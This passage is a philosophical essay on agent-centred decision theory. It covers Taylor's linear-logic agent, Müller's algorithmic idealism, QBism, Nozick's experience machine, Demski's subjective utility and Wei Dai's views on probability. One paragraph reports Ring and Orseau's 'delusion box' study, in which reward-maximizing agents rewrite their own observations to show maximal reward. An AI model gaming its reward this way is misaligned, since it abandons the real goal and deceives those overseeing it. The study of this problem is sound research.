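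She returned, with some hesitation, to her first answer after modelling the choice in *linear logic*, where using a premise can consume it. If a dollar buys either a candy bar or a gumball, you can derive either one from the dollar but not both. Her model of the five-and-ten problem has four rules, with ⊗ meaning "together with":

- Start → End ⊗ $5 ⊗ I took five
- Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ I took ten
- I took five → my program returns "five"
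- I took ten → my program returns "ten"

There is only one Start, so the agent can use only one of the first two rules. It can consider both while planning, but there will never be a fact about what both would have led to. The rules let the agent infer what its program returns only from what it has done. Taylor also sets no limit on how long the program can run. If the program had to return within a fixed number of steps, the agent could run it for that many steps and then do the opposite of what it returned.

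These rules don't prevent the agent from analysing its program in some other way. If it learned that the program returns "five", assuming that it takes the $10 would lead to a contradiction, from which any reward would follow, even $1,000,000. Taylor's agent would then take the $10 to get that reward, so the program wouldn't return "five". Playing chicken gives the agent the same protection.

### The view from inside and the view from outside

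Taylor admits that her agent has a kind of free will by definition, and tries only to show that this assumption is consistent with physics. One commenter objected that perfect predictors require determinism, which excludes free will. Taylor replied that the agent never tries to do one thing and finds C doing another, so nothing about C obstructs it. The commenter answered that this showed only that the illusion of free will is compatible with determinism. The commenter argued that the outside view should take precedence when it conflicts with the inside view, just as someone who feels like a million dollars but has no money in the bank is not a millionaire.

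Taylor compared the two views to frames of reference in physics. Two observers can assign different speeds to the same object, and both can be right. The commenter replied that relativity doesn't make everything relative, since the speed of light is the same for all observers. Determinism is a claim about the whole universe, so Taylor needed a specific reason to think its truth varies with the observer.

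Taylor gave her own post as an example. A few days before writing it, she believed it was not yet determined whether she would write it, and afterwards she believed it was. The commenter replied that the earlier belief is false if determinism is true. Taylor then said that "determined" was a confusing word and "already happened" would be clearer. This was a significant concession, because determinists agree that future events haven't happened yet.

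Taylor also argued that there is no view from nowhere, since every outside view belongs to someone at another time and place. The commenter pointed out that physics can still calculate how things will look to other observers. Taylor said she was offering a coherent picture rather than a proof. That is a reasonable aim, but someone who already accepts the outside view can find her picture coherent and still have no reason to adopt it.

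Ismael offers a better reason for thinking that determinism looks different from inside the universe. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so only part of the universe can have affected you by now. Influences from farther away will reach you in the next second, so the events that could have affected you by now never fully determine what you do a second from now. According to Ismael, relativity also gives no objective sense in which those distant events have "already" happened. The complete state of the universe may still fix the future, but no one inside it could gather all that information beforehand.

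This argument gives Taylor limited support. A predictor who knows C's program and inputs can be right nearly every time without knowing the complete state of the universe. The argument also starts from relativity, so it can't show that agency is more basic than physics.

Ismael also explains why choices seem free from the agent's point of view, without treating that freedom as basic. If you ask a machine "What answer are you about to display?", any answer it displays will be correct, so it can display whichever one has the best effects. Similarly, you can't be wrong about what you are deciding to do, so your evidence about the future doesn't force one decision on you. Physical creatures in a deterministic world could be in this position, so a theorist can accept that options look open to a deliberating agent without deriving physics from the agent's perspective.

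Taylor doesn't expect any experiment to settle such disputes. She contrasts her view with Gary Drescher's. In *Good and Real*, he calls a machine a chooser if its actions make sense as means to its goals, even though everything it does is fixed from the start. She expects that she and Drescher would predict the same experimental results but describe them differently. Her main argument for her description is that physics explains observations, and testing those explanations requires someone to act. This is a good reason to include agents in an account of science, but we could need agents to discover physical laws even if the laws don't depend on agents.

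### What happens to the four claims

Taylor starts from the open-alternatives claim, but asserts it only from the agent's point of view. She doesn't say that an observer who knew C's program would find more than one action possible.

She reconstructs the claim that actions have causal influence from testable beliefs about actions, but these beliefs don't distinguish causes from reliable signs. The agent can therefore act for the sake of a full box or a house without termites, which causal decision theory would not allow.

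The embedding claim becomes the hypothesis that the agent effectively runs on C. This is weaker than the original claim, because Taylor's agent remains distinct from the computer whose behaviour it always matches. Someone who thinks that people are physical systems would say that Taylor has described a perfect correlation but left out its explanation, which is that the agent is the computer.

Taylor does not start by assuming an external world, because she rejects descriptions made from no one's point of view. Her approach still serves much of the purpose of that assumption, since the agent's hypotheses are about matches, falling objects and computers, and results can refute them whatever the agent would like to believe. When a commenter asked whether this was idealism, she said it was closer to Bayesianism, which also starts from one subject's beliefs without claiming that everything is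 mental.

The recovered world is narrow because the decision theory covers only rewards that the agent observes. It doesn't yet cover the preferences of a parent who wants their children to be happy after the parent's death. Taylor also describes the view as nearly solipsistic, since it has a single agent and doesn't yet define what it would mean for other agents to exist. In her prisoner's dilemma, the twin is only a second computer, and the agent cooperates without having to believe that anyone else is making a choice.

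## What is left of decision theory without an external world

Taylor starts from the agent but still recovers a physical world. Müller (2026), in *Algorithmic Idealism*, goes further and denies that any physical world is fundamental. For Müller, a physicist, the basic question is what you should expect to experience next, and the answer is given by a mathematical rule from which the appearance of a world follows.

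An agent without an external world can still have probabilities, but it is much less clear what it can want.

### Expecting without a world

Müller begins with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it as a simulation. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor replies that there is a human being now, there will be a computer running a simulation later, and there is nothing else to know. Müller thinks the patient's question is a good one and that no outside description of the world can answer it. The simulated person will say they woke up, whether the patient survived or a copy with the same memories took their place.

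The theory has two postulates. The first is that at any moment you are a *self state*, a pattern that includes your experiences and your memories, conscious or not. The pattern is all there is to you, so you aren't the instance of it in one particular brain on one particular planet. The second is that you move from one self state to another by chance, with the probabilities a universal method of induction would assign given your current state.

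*Law without law* (2020) makes this precise in what Müller calls the *bit model*. A self state is a string of 0s and 1s, and each step adds one bit. If x is the current string and b is the next bit, then:

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

P(x), the *algorithmic probability* of x, is roughly the probability that a universal computer produces output starting with x when each bit of its program is chosen by tossing a coin. Coin tosses are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so strings with short descriptions are more probable.

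A toy version has only two programs. One prints 1 forever and is three bits long, so it has a weight of 1/8. The other prints random bits and is two bits long, so it has a weight of 1/4. The chance that the first bit is a 1 is 2/3. After ten 1s in a row, the random program's weight has shrunk by a factor of 1,024, and the chance of another 1 is 1025/1026, or 99.9%. The real model includes every program, and no computer can calculate its probabilities exactly. In that model, the chance of a 0 after *n* 1s is usually around 1/*n*.

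Someone who believes in an external world would treat 99.9% as a good guess about whatever produces the bits. In Müller's theory, nothing produces them, and 99.9% is the objective chance of what happens to you. So mathematical facts about self states and their chances still don't depend on the agent's point of view. The theory drops only the physical world that most people would use to explain them.

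### How a shared world appears

Traditional idealists struggle to explain why experience is so orderly if there is no world behind it. Müller's answer is a theorem about the bit model. If the shortest program that simulates a process is K bits long, then with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ, your chances will converge to those you would have if that process were generating your experiences. You can then treat the process as your external world. This minimum probability is higher for simpler worlds, at about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program.

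This result is real, but it explains less than it seems to. The guaranteed probability for a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe is only about 10⁻³⁰¹. More importantly, the second postulate already makes simple continuations more likely. Müller therefore assumes that induction works and concludes that there will seem to be a lawful world, which reverses the realist's argument from a lawful world to the reliability of induction. His assumption is simpler in one respect, because it doesn't include any particular laws, but we also can't use it to predict which laws we will find.

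Other people appear in your world as patterns too. Suppose you are almost certain to see your friend Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow. In ordinary physics, it follows trivially that Bob is almost certain to see it himself. Müller has to prove this, because in his theory Bob's chances depend on Bob's own self state and not on your world. If that state contains enough information to work out the laws of your world, your chances of seeing Bob watch the sunrise nearly match his chances of seeing it, and in that sense you and Bob share a world.

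What you see happen to a person can also differ from what that person is likely to experience. Suppose you run a simulated world containing a person called Charlie, and you place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house. The Charlie on your screen is astonished. But you haven't changed her self state, and nothing in it made a rabbit likely, so the Charlie you had been watching will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit. The astonished person on your screen is just as conscious, but is what Müller calls a *probabilistic changeling*, someone whose experiences in your world are very unlikely from their own point of view.

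Müller uses the same idea to deal with *Boltzmann brains*, brains that form by chance out of random matter, with false memories, and usually fall apart almost at once. If the universe lasts long enough, they may vastly outnumber ordinary brains, and some will match yours exactly. On Müller's view, you can ask only what will happen next, not which of these brains you are. Induction from your memories favours another ordinary day on Earth, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

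The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external world, challenges this in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026). A self state includes information that the agent isn't aware of. For example, an insect's nervous system may register the edge of a table before the insect falls off. A Boltzmann brain might likewise contain traces of the chaos around it, which would make its destruction predictable. Müller replies that these brains form by chance, so nearly all of them carry no information about their surroundings. This is a good reply for typical Boltzmann brains, which are the ones that cause the problem.

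McQueen's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a relative you are talking to makes an unlikely transition into a chaotic state, while you go on seeing them as normal. If a self travels from state to state, you seem to be left talking to a body with no self in it. If there are only states, it is unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of. Müller denies that any self travels, and holds that every successor is as conscious as the others. He also points out that physicists use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what they mean. But quantum probabilities can be checked against repeated experiments that everyone can observe, and McQueen and Müller agree that the meaning of Müller's probabilities needs more work. Their meaning matters for decisions because an agent that weights its possible futures by these probabilities should be able to explain why a less probable successor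 counts for less.

### Prediction without choice

The rule gives the chance of the next state given the current one, and doesn't include actions. When a critic complains that these agents never choose anything, Müller replies that physical theories don't mention free will either, and that a person can be the source of their decisions even if a law governs how that person changes.

That is a fair reply about free will, but a decision theorist needs a probability for each outcome *given each option*, and the agent could get one in at least two ways. It could treat its act as part of its next self state and ask what is likely to follow a state that includes a memory of taking one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, this gives EDT's figures and leads to one-boxing. Or the agent could treat its act as an intervention in the world it appears to live in. Müller allows interventions in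 this looser sense. An agent reasoning this way would hold the contents of the opaque box fixed and take both boxes.

So algorithmic idealism doesn't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, and it doesn't give the agent a goal. Müller's theory makes predictions in a way closely related to AIXI's, but unlike AIXI it has no actions or rewards. It is a theory of what to expect, and someone would have to combine it with a theory of choice.

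### Betting on a world that answers back

*QBism*, an interpretation of quantum mechanics developed by the physicists Christopher Fuchs, Rüdiger Schack and others, also starts with the agent, but it makes choice central. In *A QBist reads Merleau-Ponty*, Schack (2022) defines an agent as something that can act freely on parts of the world outside itself and to which the consequences matter. Measuring a particle is one such action. The result is an experience of the agent's that didn't exist before the measurement, and quantum theory helps the agent bet on what it will be.

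Physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results with the *Born rule*. Most treat it as a law about what nature will do, but QBists treat it as a rule for keeping an agent's bets consistent with one another. *QBism, Polishing Some Points* (Fuchs and Stacey, 2025) illustrates this with a particle whose spin an agent can measure in different directions. Once the agent has settled its expectations for three perpendicular directions, the Born rule fixes its expectation for every other direction.

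For example, suppose you are 80% confident of getting "up" in each of two perpendicular directions. You should then be 92% confident of getting "up" in the direction halfway between them. If you were 90% confident in each of the first two, the same calculation would give 107%, so you would have to revise your beliefs, but the Born rule doesn't determine how. You might lower both figures or decide you had misjudged one.

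Müller's view of probability is quite different. He holds that everything an agent has experienced, taken together, determines one correct set of probabilities for what comes next. Fuchs and Stacey quote this claim and reject it, because no agent has a complete record of its experience, and two agents can reasonably assign different probabilities even to the same particle. They treat the rules of probability as objective standards, but not the particular probabilities an agent assigns.

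QBists are not idealists, though they are sometimes mistaken for them because they deny that quantum states exist outside anyone's head. Schack wants an account of "a real world beyond any particular agent's experience" and describes idealism as a trap. QBists also treat each agent as a physical system from other agents' points of view. But they reject a complete description of the world from nobody's point of view. In terms of the four claims, they accept that choices have causal influence, that alternatives are open, and that there is a world for agents to act on, but they don't think laws of nature dictate what happens in it.

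It is less clear what justifies QBists in assuming an external world. *The Limit and Its Ground* (2026) objects that if agents who break the Born rule can be trapped into bets they are certain to lose, this shows that inconsistency is harmful but not what the world is like. *QBism, Where Next?* (2023) contains the beginnings of an answer. The Born rule demands more than ordinary consistency, and agents in a different kind of world would do better with a different rule, so the rule's usefulness is evidence about the world. This inference is reasonable, but it supports only the modest conclusion that the rule works well in our world.

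### Helping strangers, or seeming to

Suppose ten strangers are going blind. You can pay $1,000 for operations that will save their sight, and they will send you letters of thanks. Or you can pay $100 for ten forged letters and a pill that makes you forget they are forged. Every $100 you spend lowers your utility by 1 unit. If your utility depends only on your experiences, the experience of having saved ten people's sight adds 20 units. If it depends on what happens to the strangers, their keeping their sight adds 20 units.

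| | Only your experiences count | What happens to the strangers counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the operations | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Buy the forgeries | 20 − 1 = 19 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

EDT, CDT and FDT all give the same advice here, because nobody is predicting you and there are no hidden correlations. Any difference in the choice comes entirely from the utilities. If the strangers' sight is only part of what you care about, the operations beat the forgeries once it makes up more than 45% of the total.

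The second column makes a practical difference, even though you will be equally satisfied afterwards whichever you do. You choose before taking the pill, when you still know that buying the forgeries leaves ten people blind, and the calculation uses what you believe when you choose.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the *experience machine*. You would float in a tank while scientists stimulated your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose a lifetime of such experiences in advance, and you wouldn't know you were in the tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

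Refusing might also reflect a dislike of change. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and many of them preferred to stay connected. That weakens the argument that everyone values reality for its own sake. But it doesn't show that people value only experience, since those who stay may be attached to their existing lives and relationships.

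Artificial agents can face a version of the same choice. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving an agent a *delusion box*, which lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them. An agent that maximizes a reward signal will set the box to show the highest reward. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes will also use the box, and an agent that tries to predict its observations will use it to make them easy to predict. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent seeking knowledge would not keep using the box, since it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed avoiding the problem by defining an agent's utility over its model of the environment instead of over its observations.

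An algorithmic idealist can value more than their own experiences, so they aren't quite confined to the first column of the table. If the strangers' self states are complex enough, their chances match what you see happening to them, so someone other than you experiences going blind. Suppose you value the strangers' sight but are only *q* sure that they have experiences. The operations are then worth 20*q* − 10, so you should pay for them if *q* is more than 50%. Müller's theory gives you grounds for a high *q*.

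The problem is that the theory contains too many people. Müller holds that every self state exists as a mathematical pattern, whether or not anything in your world represents it, so sighted and blind versions of the strangers exist whatever you do. You also can't change the chance of moving from one state to another, because it is a mathematical fact. If your utility depends on the whole collection of self states, the operations achieve nothing and cost you 10. You have a reason to pay only if you care especially about the people who share your world.

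The same reasoning leads Müller to the unsettling conclusions that having a child or starting a simulation lets you share a world with a mind that would have existed anyway, and that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end the lives of the people in it. Anyone who wanted to switch off a simulation full of people could cite this in their defence, but it would be a poor defence while the meaning of the probabilities behind it is not yet clear.

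### Wanting things you will never see

Demski's forum post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) undermines the common assumption that anyone who wants more than experiences must have a utility function over complete states of the world. On that assumption, giving up fundamental world-states would leave only experiences to value.

Demski argues against what he calls *reductive utility*, the view that utility is a computable function of a complete description of the world at its most basic level. On this view, a person's preferences about their friends must be translatable, in principle, into preferences about particles, or whatever else the world is made of. Demski prefers *subjective utility*, which uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to assign utilities directly to propositions the agent can think about. For example, "The strangers can see" can have a utility even if the agent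 has no idea what strangers are ultimately made of.

In one of his examples, an agent wants someone to press a button, no matter when. A complete history of the button is an endless sequence of days, and the agent assigns 1 to any history in which someone presses it and 0 to the history in which nobody ever does. No computer could calculate this function in general, because if nobody has pressed the button after a million days, somebody might still press it the next day. Reductive utility therefore rules out a preference that seems to make sense.

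In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent needs only probabilities and utilities for "someone eventually presses the button" and "nobody ever does". If the utilities are 1 and 0 and the agent is 90% confident that someone will press the button, its expected utility is 0.9. If its confidence falls to 60% after a year, its expected utility falls to 0.6. The agent never has to inspect a complete history, and it may never observe whether it got what it wanted.

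This is a good answer to the assumption that an agent without fundamental world-states can value only experiences, but it leaves open whether the propositions are about anything. Your preferences can consistently include wanting Sherlock Holmes to be happy, but a donation can't help him because he doesn't exist. An agent that values the strangers' sight still needs there to be a fact about whether they can see, even if it doesn't need a theory of what makes that fact true.

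### Caring instead of believing

If you have to care especially about your own world to have a reason to help, you might wonder whether probabilities were ever about anything else. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, considered this in a 2009 post called *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* It compares four answers:

| What is real | What a probability measures | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
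| One possible world | Your belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary that this world is the real one |
| All possible worlds | Your belief about which world you are in | Before you observe anything, you have no reason to favour some worlds, but you can't weight them all equally |
| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real each world is | The degrees seem arbitrary |
| All possible worlds | How much you care about each world | What you care about seems arbitrary, but perhaps values are allowed to be |

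The last answer is less strange than it sounds, because expected utility multiplies each probability by a utility, and your choices depend only on the products. Suppose a bet wins you 30 in world A and loses you 10 in world B. If you think A is 30% likely and care about both worlds equally, the bet is worth 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 10 = 2. If both worlds are real and you give A 30% of your concern and B 70%, the sum is the same, so nobody could tell from your bets which case describes you.

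This reading also makes updateless agents easier to understand. An agent that pays in the counterfactual mugging after seeing heads seems to be ignoring what it has seen if probabilities are beliefs. But if probabilities measure how much the agent cares about each world, it knows how the coin landed in its own world and is paying $10 to benefit someone in another world that it cares about just as much.

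But if probability is only a measure of caring, wishful thinking is hard to criticize. Someone who smokes two packs a day might say that they care only about worlds in which smoking is harmless. We would ordinarily call their belief about smoking false or badly supported. On Dai's last reading, they have made no factual mistake and merely have an unusual preference. Most people care more about simple, lawful worlds, but other people's preferences give the smoker no reason to change.

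The reading also leaves the orderliness of experience unexplained. If all possible worlds are real, some match your life exactly until this moment and then turn into noise. Not caring about those worlds is a good reason not to plan for them, but it is not a reason to be surprised if you find yourself in one. Müller's theory does better because it makes noise objectively unlikely. QBists would reject both accounts, since they think probabilities are beliefs about a single, unfinished world.

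### Decisions that would change

Most decisions stay the same, because Müller designed the theory to agree with physics in ordinary circumstances. An algorithmic idealist should still carry an umbrella and insure the house.

Someone who took Boltzmann brains seriously might make different decisions. Suppose you can spend the next moment on a pleasant daydream worth 1, or on planning something that will be worth 10 next week. If you are 99% sure that you are a Boltzmann brain with only a moment to live, planning is worth 0.1, and you should daydream. An algorithmic idealist would value planning at nearly 10. But realists also have a reason to plan. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that if you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of learning physics are false, so you have no good grounds for believing the theory that made you think you were one.

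The patient's decision is more clearly affected. Suppose signing the contract loses the patient 10 units of utility and waking up in the simulation is worth 100. The patient should sign if the chance of waking up is above 10%. Müller thinks this chance exists, although nobody can yet calculate it for a real brain. The doctor thinks there is no fact for the probability to describe, so on the doctor's view the patient can't start the calculation.

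The patient needs this number only if they are paying for their own future experiences. In Müller's story, the patient also has a daughter. If the patient wants her to have a parent who remembers her and can talk to her, the doctor has already told them enough. A computer will run the simulation and talk to her whether or not the patient wakes up.
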